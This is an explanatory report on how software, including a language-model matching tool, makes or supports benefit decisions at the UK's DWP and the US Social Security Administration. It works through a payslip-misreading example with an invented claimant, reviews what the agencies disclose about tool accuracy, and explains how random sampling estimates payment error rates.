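# Automated decisions in UK and US benefits systems: finding errors, checking by sample, and answering for wrong awards

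## How software enters a benefit decision and where errors arise

Social security agencies in the United Kingdom and the United States use software at almost every stage of paying a benefit. Programs read forms and letters, link records from different departments, apply the entitlement rules and select cases for review. Some payments go out each month without an official considering the individual case. For other benefits, the software supplies a fact or a warning and a caseworker decides. The award can be wrong either way, and how easily the error is found depends a good deal on where in the process it arose.

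### The agencies

In Great Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the State Pension and most working-age and disability benefits, although the Scottish Government now runs some of these in Scotland. DWP pays more than 23 million people, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Benefits and pensions cost DWP £311.2 billion in 2025-26 (National Audit Office, *Report on Accounts*, 2026). HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit and collects the wage data that DWP uses to work out means-tested awards.

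In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) pays federal retirement, survivors' and disability insurance, as well as Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested payment for older and disabled people. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability compensation and pensions to former members of the armed forces, and benefits to their survivors. States run much of the rest of the system. Each state runs its own unemployment insurance programme under federal law, and states also decide who qualifies for Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) and food assistance. State agencies also make most of the initial medical decisions on SSA disability claims, following federal rules. A programming fault may therefore affect one state or the whole country.

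### One claim, from payslip to payment

Universal Credit is DWP's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Each month the system adds up a household's maximum amount and takes off 55p for every pound of earnings, the rate given in the government's guide *Universal Credit*. Parents and people whose health limits their work can earn a fixed sum, the work allowance, before this reduction starts.

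Ms Dunn, an invented claimant, is 30, rents a flat and has one child, born in 2019. Her take-home pay is £1,250 a month. For 2026-27 her standard allowance is £424.90, the amount for her child is £303.94 and her work allowance is £427. DWP set out these rates in *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* and confirmed them in February 2026 under the title *Benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* (2025). If Universal Credit also covers £600 of rent, her maximum amount is £1,328.84.

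Her wage would normally reach DWP without any payslip. Employers must report pay to HMRC's Real Time Information system on or before payday, according to DWP's staff guidance, *Real Time Information*. Every day DWP sends HMRC the National Insurance numbers of employed claimants, and HMRC returns the income data it holds on them. Just after a claimant's monthly assessment period ends, a DWP database removes duplicate reports and totals the earnings. The Universal Credit system then calculates the award and sends the amount to the payments system. Most of this account comes from a DWP reply to a freedom of information request, reprinted in *You reap what you code* (2023) by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that advises on benefits and campaigns about them.

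The regulations allow exceptions. If the HMRC figure is wrong, if no figure has arrived, or if the employer is unlikely to report accurately or on time, DWP must decide the wage from other evidence, such as payslips and bank statements. Ms Dunn's employer has failed to report, so she uploads a photograph of her payslip. Software extracts the wage, and a second program attaches it to her record by her National Insurance number. (Ms Dunn and the payslip reader are inventions. The rates, the rules and the wage feed are real.)

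The software reads £1,250 as £1,520.

| | Correct wage | Misread wage |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay counted | £1,250.00 | £1,520.00 |
| Pay above the £427 work allowance | £823.00 | £1,093.00 |
| Reduction at 55% | £452.65 | £601.15 |
| Award (£1,328.84 less the reduction) | £876.19 | £727.69 |

The £270 error costs her £148.50 for the month, which is 55% of £270. If she instead takes home £1,520 and the software reads £1,250, DWP overpays her by £148.50. Over a year, the overpayment would reach £1,782. For an ordinary overpayment, DWP can deduct at most 15% of the standard allowance each month, or £63.74 for a single person of her age. At that rate, it would need 28 months to recover the money.

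The same misreading can also do no harm. A single person of 30 with no child, no rent to cover and no health condition has a maximum award of £424.90 and no work allowance, so a wage of either £1,250 or £1,520 reduces the award to nothing.

Before payment, a risk model may score the case, and a high score may send it to a caseworker. Ms Dunn's underpayment could easily pass this stage, because fraud models are built to flag claimants who receive too much. The National Audit Office found that DWP's systems do not let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant, so a caseworker who opened the case might still be unable to spot the mistake. The payment and the notice then go out. If the notice shows the wage used, Ms Dunn may be the first person to compare it with her payslip.

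### Extraction, matching and rule errors

An extraction error occurs when software takes a wrong value from a document or form, or misses one. This can happen even with a clearly printed payslip, because payslips often show gross pay, net pay and totals for the year side by side. *Universal credit and employee pay*, from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), notes that Universal Credit depends on net pay. A program that picks up the gross figure has therefore extracted the wrong wage, even if it read every digit correctly.

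In a matching error, the value is correct, but the software links it to the wrong person, record or category. Ms Dunn's wage might be recorded on another claimant's account, or her June pay might be counted towards July. CPAG collected such a case from an adviser whose client had lost his job. HMRC's feed dated his final wages two weeks after they reached his bank, which moved them into the next assessment period and left him with no entitlement. Software that assigns health conditions to categories, such as DWP's medical matching tool, can make the same type of error.

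A rule error is a fault in the programmed entitlement rules. Suppose the old work allowance of £411 stayed in the code after April 2026, when the figure rose to £427. Ms Dunn would lose 55% of £16, or £8.80 a month, and so would every other claimant with the same allowance and high enough earnings. Across 100,000 such households, the loss would be £880,000 a month. Every wage would be correct and on the right record, so a reviewer comparing payslips with the system would not find the error.

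A dispute over the programmed treatment of wages reached the Court of Appeal in 2020. Four working single mothers, all paid monthly, had paydays close to the boundary between assessment periods. When a weekend or bank holiday moved their payday, two wages fell in one period and none in the next. For Ms Dunn this would mean awards of £188.69 and £1,328.84 instead of two awards of £876.19. She would lose £234.85 over the two months, because the work allowance has no effect in a month without earnings. One of the mothers had to decline a promotion and another felt compelled to give up her job. The court held that it was irrational, and so unlawful, to count both wages in one period. Amended regulations, recorded in a DWP memo to staff, came into force in November 2020 and allow DWP to move a payment into a neighbouring period. The software was applying the regulations as DWP understood them,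 so the fault was legal in origin, but its effect on claimants was the same as that of a coding mistake.

Coded rules for earnings still miss some cases. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, this happens because of irregular pay patterns and differences in how employers report earnings, and staff then have to correct the award.

The information may also be wrong before any agency's software processes it. An adviser told CPAG of an employer who had reported pay for the year to date as monthly pay, so the feed showed £12,723 for one month. A claimant described a reported income of £2,555 that she had never received, and her former employer told her that she was no longer on its books. She never learned the cause, and could not have distinguished an employer's mistake from a matching error or a fault in DWP's own database. These individual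 accounts from interviews and advisers are good evidence that such errors happen, but they don't show how often.

### Why a rule error spreads

A caseworker who types £1,520 instead of £1,250 affects one household. An error in a software rule is more harmful because it recurs each month in every case that meets the same conditions, until someone changes the code. It can also be easier to repair, because once the agency understands the fault, it can search for everyone who meets those conditions.

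This contrast has exceptions. A badly designed screen can lead hundreds of officials to make the same mistake. CPAG found that the drop-down menu of reasons for refusing a Universal Credit claim included failure to attend an appointment, which is not by itself a legal ground for refusal. It estimated that staff refused up to 11% of claims in 2019 on this basis, including some from people who may have been entitled. A data fault can also recur for one person. CPAG (2026) publishes a template letter for claimants whose wage feed is wrong again after DWP has accepted and corrected the same error.

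### Fixed rules, risk models and language models

The Universal Credit calculation follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same award. Anyone with the regulations and a calculator can check it, as in the table above. A fault in the calculation recurs in every case it applies to, so a reviewer who independently works out one affected award should see it.

Statistical risk models score cases using patterns in past ones. DWP has used one since May 2022 to assess requests for Universal Credit advances, early payments that claimants later repay. The model refers high-risk requests to a caseworker, and by October 2025 four more models were in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office. The regulations don't define a correct score, so a reviewer has to ask how many of the flagged cases were wrong, how many wrong cases went unflagged, and whether the flags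 fall too heavily on some groups.

Language models, which developers train on large amounts of text, can extract facts from documents with no standard layout, such as a doctor's letter or an employer's email. Their errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. A model may return a plausible wage where the document gives none, or interpret two similar letters differently. One agency may use all three technologies on the same claim, and if a model misreads a wage, even a correctly programmed rule will calculate the wrong award from it.

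### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is a decision on entitlement or amount that software makes without a person deciding the individual case. Examples are the monthly recalculation of a Universal Credit award from the wage feed and the VA's automated awards to survivors. In decision support, software gives a caseworker a fact, a match or a flag, and the caseworker decides. DWP's model for advances is an example.

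DWP's *Personal information charter* defines automated decision-making in much the same way, as a decision without any human involvement. It commits DWP not to make such decisions where they significantly affect a person unless the law allows it. It also states that DWP does not use artificial intelligence to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment. That assurance does not cover fixed-rule calculations, which can set a payment without an official or artificial intelligence. In the written answer *Social Security Benefits*, the minister Western (2026) confirmed that DWP uses automated decision-making in some areas. He said that claimants receive notice when an automated decision may have been made and can ask for a human to review it.

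Some steps in Universal Credit are more automated than others. The article *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* describes core processes, from eligibility to payment, as having passed from officials to automated systems, while CPAG stresses that many decisions remain fully clerical. The wage calculation is automated, but a dispute over whether the wage is right still goes to an official. Even when an official is involved, they add little to an automated decision if they approve whatever the screen shows.

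### Official error and claimant error

DWP sorts wrong payments by who caused them. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) defines official error as a wrong payment that DWP, HMRC or a local authority caused by assessing the case mistakenly, acting late or not acting, and to which nobody outside the body at fault materially contributed. Claimant error is an overpayment caused by the claimant giving inaccurate or incomplete information, or not reporting a change, with no suspicion of fraudulent intent. If there is such suspicion, DWP counts the case as fraud. For 2025-26 the National Audit Office reports estimated overpayments of £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimant error and £1.1 billion from official error. Official error also caused £1.2 billion of underpayments. None of these categories separates software faults from staff mistakes.

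The same £148.50 can therefore be counted in different statistics. If DWP's software misreads Ms Dunn's payslip, the result is official error, whether she gains or loses. If she uploads an old payslip with a lower wage, the overpayment is claimant error, or fraud if DWP suspects she did it deliberately. If the old payslip shows a higher wage and she loses money, DWP calls the shortfall unfulfilled eligibility and publishes it separately from fraud and error. An employer's false report doesn't fit these definitions well, because someone outside the department contributed to the error and the claimant may have supplied nothing wrong.

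The National Audit Office disputes part of this sorting. DWP sometimes records a claimant error when a person fails to declare income from another benefit, even though DWP's records show that income. The auditors have argued since 2018-19 that these are official errors, and they put the overpayments from failing to consider income from other benefits at £62 million in 2025-26. Their argument is persuasive because DWP already had the information and did not use it. American agencies report improper payments, a term that covers any payment that should not have been made or was made in the wrong amount, including underpayments, whoever was at fault.

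### Amount, evidence and notice

An auditor checking Ms Dunn's file can ask whether £876.19 was the right amount, whether the evidence on file supported it, and whether the notice met the law. Audits often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ. A caseworker who has no payslip and copies last month's £1,250 may get the amount right without evidence. A genuine payslip may support an award that turns out to be wrong when the employer corrects the payroll. An accurate, well-documented award can still come with a defective notice. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) reports that UK legislation prescribes no particular form for notices, but that judges have criticised letters that omit details such as the type of decision, the earlier decision it changes or the date it takes effect.

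DWP's published error rates mainly measure whether it paid the right amount. They exclude procedural failures that have no financial effect on the award, and the headline count of incorrect cases ignores differences of 10p or less. When a claimant does not supply the evidence reviewers ask for and DWP ends the claim, DWP assumes fraud in its statistics. When such a claimant returns to Universal Credit, DWP now checks the outstanding evidence and removes the assumed fraud if the evidence supports the claim. This change reduced the Universal Credit fraud estimate for 2024-25 by £130 million.

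## What DWP and SSA disclose about their own tools

DWP's error statistics do not separate software faults from staff mistakes, so they cannot show how well any one tool works. DWP and SSA publish some information about individual tools in transparency records, lists of AI uses, privacy notices and answers to legislators. These accounts are good evidence of what a tool is for and when in a claim it is used, but weaker evidence of how often it goes wrong, because the agency chooses the test, judges the results and decides what to publish. For most tools, the accounts include no accuracy figure.

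### Online medical matching at DWP

UK public bodies use a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. They explain what each tool does, who built it, which data it uses and how staff review its output. One record, DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, dates from February 2025.

Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) is a benefit for people whose disability or health condition limits how much they can work. People who claim online describe their condition in a free-text box, and DWP assigns the description a code from its Incapacity Reference Guide. Staff used to do this by reading every entry, but in July 2020 DWP introduced software to make the first match. By DWP's count, the tool has since processed more than 780,000 cases and saved 42,500 hours, or a little over three minutes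 a case. DWP does not say whether it deducted the time staff spent correcting wrong matches.

The first version relied on fuzzy matching, which compares the spelling of words and phrases, not their meaning. It matched "chronic fatigue" to "chronic renal failure", and a partial amputation of the foot to "partially sighted". Only 35% of its matches were right, and staff had to deal with the other 65% by hand.

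In 2024 DWP replaced fuzzy matching with a language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts each phrase into a list of 384 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the program returns the code of the listed condition whose numbers are closest. For example, "chronic fatigue" is now matched to "fatigue". In a test on 360 entries, 87% of the new matches were correct.

The model cannot return a condition that is not on DWP's list. However, some condition on the list will always be the closest match, and DWP describes no minimum score below which the program returns nothing. A rare illness, or an entry that is not an illness, may therefore receive a code.

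A second program registers the claim on the benefit system under the closest matching code. An agent then reviews the case and decides whether to award ESA, so the tool serves as decision support. The agent's screen lists checking the code as a task, and DWP trains staff not to simply accept the result. But the code is already on the system when the agent opens the case, so the software's choice stays in place if the agent approves it without checking.

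### What the 87% covers

The 87% figure applies only to the new version of the model, not to all 780,000 cases. DWP finished the data protection and equality assessments for that version in late August and early September 2024. If it went live soon afterwards, it had been running for about five of the tool's 55 months when DWP published the record. Most of the cases would then have gone through the older version, which was right 35% of the time. Across 780,000 cases, an error rate of 13% would mean about 101,000 wrong matches, and a rate of 65% about 507,000. The real number is probably much nearer to the higher figure. Both figures are approximate because DWP measured accuracy by condition and volume by case, and a claimant can enter more than one condition.

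DWP collected the 360 test entries by recording what claimants typed over a few hours. It kept the period short because people may put sensitive information in a free-text box. DWP calls the data set small. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points around the 87% figure, and a few hours of claims may not resemble a whole year's. But DWP appears to have tested both versions on the same entries, and a rise from 35% to 87% is far too large to be chance.

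DWP does not say who judged whether a match was correct. It presents "fatigue" as a good match for "chronic fatigue", but a claimant with chronic fatigue syndrome might well disagree.

DWP planned a further check after launch, in which staff would compare a sample of live matches with what claimants had written. According to the record, that check is still outstanding because operations staff "seem to be content with the current accuracy of the solution". Elsewhere in the record, DWP gives a monthly average accuracy of 91.4%, which it describes as constantly reviewed, but it does not explain how it calculates the average. If DWP counts every match that agents left unchanged as correct, it would also be counting the wrong matches they accepted. The 87% from the test is therefore better documented, and the 91.4% is not good evidence that the tool has improved since then.

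An accuracy rate also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the tool confuses fatigue with kidney failure or one kind of back pain with another. DWP does not explain whether an uncorrected wrong code can change or delay an award. About 47 of the 360 test matches were wrong, and the record does not show how many could have harmed a claimant.

The most useful missing figure is how often staff correct the new version. Suppose it handles 10,000 conditions and gets 1,300 wrong. If agents catch 95% of the errors, 65 wrong codes remain, compared with 650 if they catch half. DWP accepts that the tool and the agent may both make a mistake on the same case. Agents corrected about two in three of the first version's matches, so they could hardly forget to check. Now only about one match in eight is wrong, which may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without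 enough checking.

### DWP's automated decisions and other tools

DWP confirms that it makes automated decisions but does not say which ones. In its *Personal information charter*, it gives no examples but promises to tell people more if it makes a significant automated decision about them. In his February 2026 answer, Western referred the questioner back to the charter for the areas concerned. He added that DWP regularly checks its systems and rigorously tests new features, but gave no results. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether claimants are told that algorithmic tools have assessed their claims, Western also pointed to the charter.

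In another reply to Parliament, DWP said that it did not use AI to make automated decisions, and that every benefit process included a review or appeal. In a separate reply, it told a member of the House of Lords that it had no plans to publish further details of the services that use automated decisions. The best documented example, the monthly Universal Credit calculation, is public largely because of a freedom of information request.

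In 2023, DWP added the charter's explicit reference to automated processing and removed references to a right of appeal, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing’* (2023).

DWP also lists its uses of profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. It profiles people to detect fraud and error, to route calls and to decide when to ask for evidence. Using profiles to decide when to ask for evidence could affect accuracy even if no software decides the award. If a profile leads DWP to ask a claimant for less evidence, a later reviewer has less evidence to check the award against.

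DWP has published records for few of its tools. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* counted about a dozen AI technologies in use at the department in 2025. Only medical matching was on the public register at the time, although disclosure had been compulsory for more than a year. The risk model for Universal Credit advances had no entry.

A second record, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, covers a tool that reads claimants' messages in their online Universal Credit journals and flags those that may need a quick response. Case managers use the flags to decide which messages to answer first. Staff previously flagged them by hand, which took more than 24 hours. DWP considered large language models for this work but does not currently use them. The tool has no part in calculating awards, but if it fails to flag an urgent message, help could be delayed for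 someone in an emergency. Neither record covers software that reads letters, payslips or medical reports.

The standard allows departments to leave gaps. In a case before the ICO, the UK's information rights regulator, DWP cited government guidance that departments need not generally publish anything they could withhold under freedom of information law. When asked in Parliament about AI and the checking of claims, DWP replied that it had to balance openness against security and could not reveal all the methods it uses to detect fraud. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* objects that DWP has withheld details as minor as coding languages and now refuses some information it used to release. Security is a convincing reason to withhold the exact signals in a fraud model, which a dishonest claimant could learn to avoid. It is a much less convincing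 reason to withhold accuracy results for a tool that reads evidence, because knowing the error rate would not help anyone cheat.

### SSA's inventory and its tools

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, combines the lists. SSA links to its own list from its page *Super intelligence at Social Security*. The agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean any kind of AI, including systems it has used for more than 20 years. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of the combined 2025 list, counts 33 uses at SSA.

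An earlier edition, from about January 2024, contains 14 entries with a short description of each. SSA may have changed or retired some of these tools since. In that edition SSA (2024) described the following tools for reading documents and sorting claims:

| Tool | Input | Output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN) | Medical records | Relevant clinical content that staff can search and view | Disability adjudicator |
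| Quick Disability Determinations | Initial application | Claims likely to succeed, for faster handling | Disability adjudicator |
| Mobile Wage Reporting | Images of payslips and payroll documents | Wage text and data | Not stated |
| Handwriting recognition | Handwritten entries on certain standard forms | Machine-readable text | Not stated |
| Duplicate Identification Process | Documents in a hearing file | Suspected duplicates | Staff preparing the case |

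SSA gave no accuracy figure for any of the 14.

IMAGEN organises the medical encounters, reports and laboratory results in long medical files so that adjudicators can find the relevant ones more easily, according to *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* by ACT-IAC, an association of government and industry technology staff. SSA also expected IMAGEN to provide a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance", which would bring it closer to advising on the decision. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* records that further development is under way with federal money.

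The main danger with a search tool is that it will miss relevant evidence. An adjudicator can reject an irrelevant page that IMAGEN brings up, but may never see a test result that it misses. A useful accuracy figure would therefore give the share of relevant findings in a file that the software identifies. Even perfect extraction would not settle the claim. In slides for an April 2026 workshop on AI and medical records, SSA explained that objective medical evidence from an acceptable medical source must establish an impairment, and that a diagnosis or medical opinion is not enough. An adjudicator would therefore be wrong to rely on a diagnosis alone, even if the software had copied it correctly from a doctor's letter.

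TechTarget's *How EHR sharing speeds up disability applications for patients* describes another program, Medical Evidence Gathering and Analysis through Health Information Technology (MEGAHIT), which obtains the records. Once a claimant has signed an authorisation, SSA asks healthcare organisations whether they hold a patient record matching the claimant's details. Participating health systems can return the record within minutes, and MEGAHIT receives and analyses it. Because the search depends on personal details, a matching error could put another patient's history on the file or miss the right record. In August, Robles (2026) reported in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* that an SSA official said the expanded service supplies complete, structured records within seconds or minutes. The statement does not show how often the search finds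 the wrong record or none.

Quick Disability Determinations scores initial applications without using medical records. Its model, built on the forms of millions of past applicants, picks out claims where an award is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. If the model selects a weak claim, the adjudicator sees it early and can refuse it, but a seriously ill person whose strong claim is overlooked waits in the ordinary queue. The second mistake is harder to find because nothing marks the claim as one, and a single accuracy percentage would combine it with the first.

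Mobile Wage Reporting, a real counterpart to the payslip reader in Ms Dunn's case, extracts text and data from images of payslips so that SSA can process them faster. SSA does not state whether anyone checks the extracted wage against the image before it affects a payment. The same question arises for handwriting recognition, which SSA uses partly to supply data to robotic process automation, software that carries out routine steps in place of a clerk. A misread digit could pass from one program to the next before a person sees it.

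Six more entries select cases for checking. One flags unusual online claims and another looks for disability decisions that are likely to be wrong. The model for Supplemental Security Income picks the cases with the highest expected overpayments. It doesn't target underpayments, so its results can't show how common they are.

### What the federal inventory leaves out

Agencies must apply extra safeguards to AI uses that they class as "high-impact". SSA put 9 of its 33 uses in this class, according to AI Analytics. Whether a use qualifies depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called this definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told the same outlet that it would be much easier to ask whether the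 tool is part of the decision-making process. Her test suits benefits work better, because IMAGEN can affect which pages the adjudicator reads even if it is never the principal basis for refusing a claim.

Agencies also leave out information about many systems they label high-impact. Across the government, they gave no answer about testing before deployment for 318 of the 445 high-impact systems, and they reported an established appeal process for 16. AI Analytics rightly treats a blank as "not stated", since an agency may have done the work without reporting it.

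OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows agencies to certify certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial software collectively, instead of giving each its own entry, unless a use is high-impact. If staff summarised medical evidence with a commercial chatbot and the agency did not class this as high-impact, the public list might not mention it.

In a 2024 letter, Senators Wyden and Crapo called it critical that SSA involve its customers and employees as it adopts AI. *Phase One Report* (2025), from the independent Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits, concluded that existing federal guidance was not enough for disability decisions. It proposed that SSA give priority to human decision-making and never use AI to limit applicants' rights. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether human decision-making has priority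 without knowing how often adjudicators depart from what the software shows them, and SSA's inventory descriptions don't include that figure.

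## What random samples can show about error rates

DWP and SSA publish few accuracy figures for individual tools, but both estimate how much of their spending is paid in the wrong amount. Reviewers check a random sample of cases, and statisticians project the results to the whole caseload. This can pick up the effects of a software fault that nobody suspects, because any award on the list from which the sample is drawn could be checked. How well it works depends on which awards are on the list, how large the sample is and how rare the fault is.

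### How DWP takes its sample

Every month the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) draws claims at random from those in payment. For the financial year ending 2026, a specialist team reviewed 13,043 claims across six benefits, about one claim in 2,000, according to DWP's methodology note. DWP published the results in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026).

| Benefit | Claims reviewed | Share of claims | Spending overpaid | Spending underpaid |
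|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 3,998 | 0.07% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Housing Benefit | 2,976 | 0.16% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Pension Credit | 1,991 | 0.15% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| State Pension | 1,496 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 1,384 | 0.04% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Disability Living Allowance | 1,198 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

For Housing Benefit and Disability Living Allowance, DWP reviewed only some groups of claimants this time and carried forward older rates for the others.

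A reviewer first compares what different government systems hold about the claimant. The reviewer then checks the case papers and computer records for official error, to see whether the award is right for the circumstances the claimant reported. An interview of 30 minutes to two hours follows, usually by telephone. For means-tested benefits, DWP asks for bank statements from every account. If the reviewer suspects fraud, a trained investigator takes over. Producing the statistics takes the equivalent of about 151 full-time staff.

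These steps would probably expose the misread payslip in Ms Dunn's claim, since her bank statement would show a payment of £1,250, while her award was based on £1,520. The outdated work allowance would be harder to find, because a reviewer who recalculated the award with DWP's own software would get the same wrong answer.

Interviewing claimants affects what DWP finds. Before 2021-22, it checked State Pension only for official error, using its own records. Once reviewers began contacting pensioners, they identified new types of error, and DWP warns against comparing the later estimates with the earlier ones.

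DWP then calculates the percentage of money overpaid or underpaid in the sample and applies it to the year's spending. Each Universal Credit claim in the sample represents roughly 1,400 in the caseload. DWP estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which suits errors that range from a few pence to a whole award. A computer draws 4,000 new samples from the original one, putting each claim back after drawing it, and calculates the error rate in each sample. DWP sorts these rates and takes the 100th and the 3,900th as the ends of the 95% confidence interval, the range in which it expects the true rate to lie.

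### The latest UK results

DWP estimates that in the year ending 2026 it overpaid £9.9 billion (confidence interval £9.1 billion to £10.7 billion), or 3.2% of benefit spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion (£1.0 billion to £1.4 billion), or 0.4%. Neither rate changed significantly from the year before. The National Audit Office gives the same amounts in its report on DWP's accounts, and its auditors recheck a random selection of the reviewed cases.

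A random sample can be too small to confirm even a large change in an error rate. The estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 9.5% to 8.5%, a difference worth almost £800 million at current spending, but with a sample of about 4,000 claims, the Department for Work and Pensions could not rule out chance. It could confirm a smaller fall, from 2.2% to 1.5%, in fraud involving earnings.

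The share of money overpaid can also understate how many awards are wrong. About one in three Pension Credit claims was overpaid, more than half of them by less than £10 a week. Errors affected 7 in 100 State Pension claims but came to only about 0.5% of spending. A fault that costs each person a few pounds would be easier to see in the number of wrong claims than in the amount of money.

### Claims and benefits outside the sample

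The six benefits in the table account for 91% of spending. For benefits that make up another 7%, DWP applies the most recently measured error rate to this year's spending. The rate for Jobseeker's Allowance dates from 2017-18. The rate for Employment and Support Allowance comes from reviews between September 2021 and August 2022, about two years before DWP added a language model to its medical matching tool, so the 2026 estimate does not include any effect the model has had on awards.

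The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has never measured the remaining 2%. It uses rates from similar benefits, except for Statutory Sick Pay, where it assumes no fraud or error. It widens the confidence intervals for older rates and those taken from other benefits. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system publication strategy* again lists Universal Credit among the benefits to be measured for the year ending 2027.

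Even for the benefits it measures, DWP samples only claims that pay something. If the payslip reader had misread Ms Dunn's £1,250 as £12,500, her award would have fallen to nothing and DWP could not have sampled her claim. On average, 8.3% of Universal Credit claims have a nil award. DWP calculates that doubling the error rate in this group would change the result by 0.1% of Universal Credit spending.

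The samples also leave out refused claims. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, DWP puts the extra underpayment at £8.4 million if refused claims have the same error rate as paid ones. If every refused claimant appealed and won as often as those who do appeal, the figure would be £304.8 million. DWP regards that as an extreme case, and it probably is, since people with strong claims are more likely to appeal. But the lower figure uses the error rate of successful claims, which would not reveal a fault that caused people to be wrongly refused.

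Reviewers also do not check the assessment behind the extra amount of Universal Credit that about 2 million households receive because of a health condition. The statistics exclude Universal Credit advances, so nobody can use the statistics to judge the risk model that DWP runs on requests for advances. For Personal Independence Payment, DWP includes £660 million in its headline figure but leaves out a larger sum, £1.03 billion, paid to people whose condition had improved but who could not reasonably have known to report it.

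The reviews finish in October, so they usually miss any change DWP makes in the last five months of the financial year. The effects of a faulty software release in November 2025 would not appear in the published estimates before May 2027.

### Software errors in the DWP figures

DWP sorts errors by reason, such as earnings, housing costs or savings, and several of its categories combine human and computer errors. The category for income from other benefits covers failures by DWP's "IT systems or staff". A Housing Benefit category covers both communication failures between computer systems and local authority staff's failure to act on a message. The closest to a software category is "uprating", which covers systems that apply an annual increase incorrectly. A misread payslip has no category of its own and would presumably count under earnings.

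DWP's way of adding up errors can also leave out official ones. When the errors in a claim add up to more than the overpayment, DWP counts fraud first, then claimant error and finally official error, until the total reaches the amount overpaid. Suppose a £500 award includes £60 that software added by mistake, and the review finds that the claimant hid savings and should have received nothing. The fraud accounts for all £500, so the £60 is left out of the official error estimate. DWP acknowledges that this may understate official error, although it affects only a small proportion of cases.

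The official error totals therefore set only a rough upper limit on the software errors that reviewers found. Software errors could make up almost any share of those totals.

### SSA's estimates

The Social Security Administration reports about $16 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025. This includes about $4.7 billion for retirement and survivors' insurance, $3.0 billion for disability insurance and $8.3 billion for Supplemental Security Income. Supplemental Security Income is the smallest of the three programmes but accounts for just over half of the total.

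Foster reports in *Social Security made about $16 billion in improper payments* that roughly $11.5 billion was overpaid and $4.5 billion underpaid, citing SSA's inspector general. The article is a news item produced with AI assistance, so these two figures are weaker evidence than the official totals.

SSA bases its estimates on stewardship reviews. Each month, reviewers take a random sample of people receiving benefits, interview each person or whoever manages their money, and reassess the non-medical parts of the award, such as earnings and living arrangements. They do not reassess whether the person is disabled. If IMAGEN missed a test result and an adjudicator made the wrong medical decision, the resulting payments would probably not count as improper in these estimates.

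SSA's totals do not separate software errors either. According to Foster, the inspector general attributes the errors to manual processing mistakes, identity checks that match too few records, and reliance on beneficiaries to report changes. Software could play a part in the identity checks, but the article gives no figure for this. The inspector general also audits SSA's reporting under the Payment Integrity Information Act (PIIA) each year, most recently in *SSA's Compliance with PIIA in FY 2025*. An agency can meet the Act's reporting requirements and still have an imprecise estimate.

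The British and American totals are not directly comparable because SSA counts underpayments regardless of who was at fault, whereas DWP leaves out unfulfilled eligibility. The National Audit Office puts unfulfilled eligibility at £3.7 billion, and adding it to DWP's overpayments and underpayments would bring the British total to £14.8 billion.

### How many cases to check

Suppose software makes 1,000,000 decisions and 0.2% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. A decision picked at random then has a 99.8% chance of being right. The chance that n random picks are all right is 0.998 multiplied by itself n times. For any error rate p, the chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

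1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision, a random sample must contain at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) decisions, where p is the share of all decisions that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 0.2%, the sample must contain at least 1,497 decisions. The total number of decisions hardly affects the sample size needed. If 20,000 out of 10 million decisions were wrong, about 1,500 checks would still give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

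DWP's State Pension sample of 1,496 claims is almost exactly this size. If a fault affected one pension in 500, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. At that rate, the fault would already affect more than 20,000 people.

If a random sample of 1,500 decisions contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or 2,000 wrong decisions in every million. At that rate, about one sample in 20 would contain no errors. Auditors often estimate this upper limit as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of decisions checked.

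Measuring an error rate takes far more checks than finding a single error. At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,500 contains three errors on average. If reviewers found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or from 400 to 5,800 wrong decisions in a million. For a margin of d either way, the usual approximation for the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

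An agency would need about 30,700 checks to estimate an error rate of 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points. Halving that margin would require four times as many checks.

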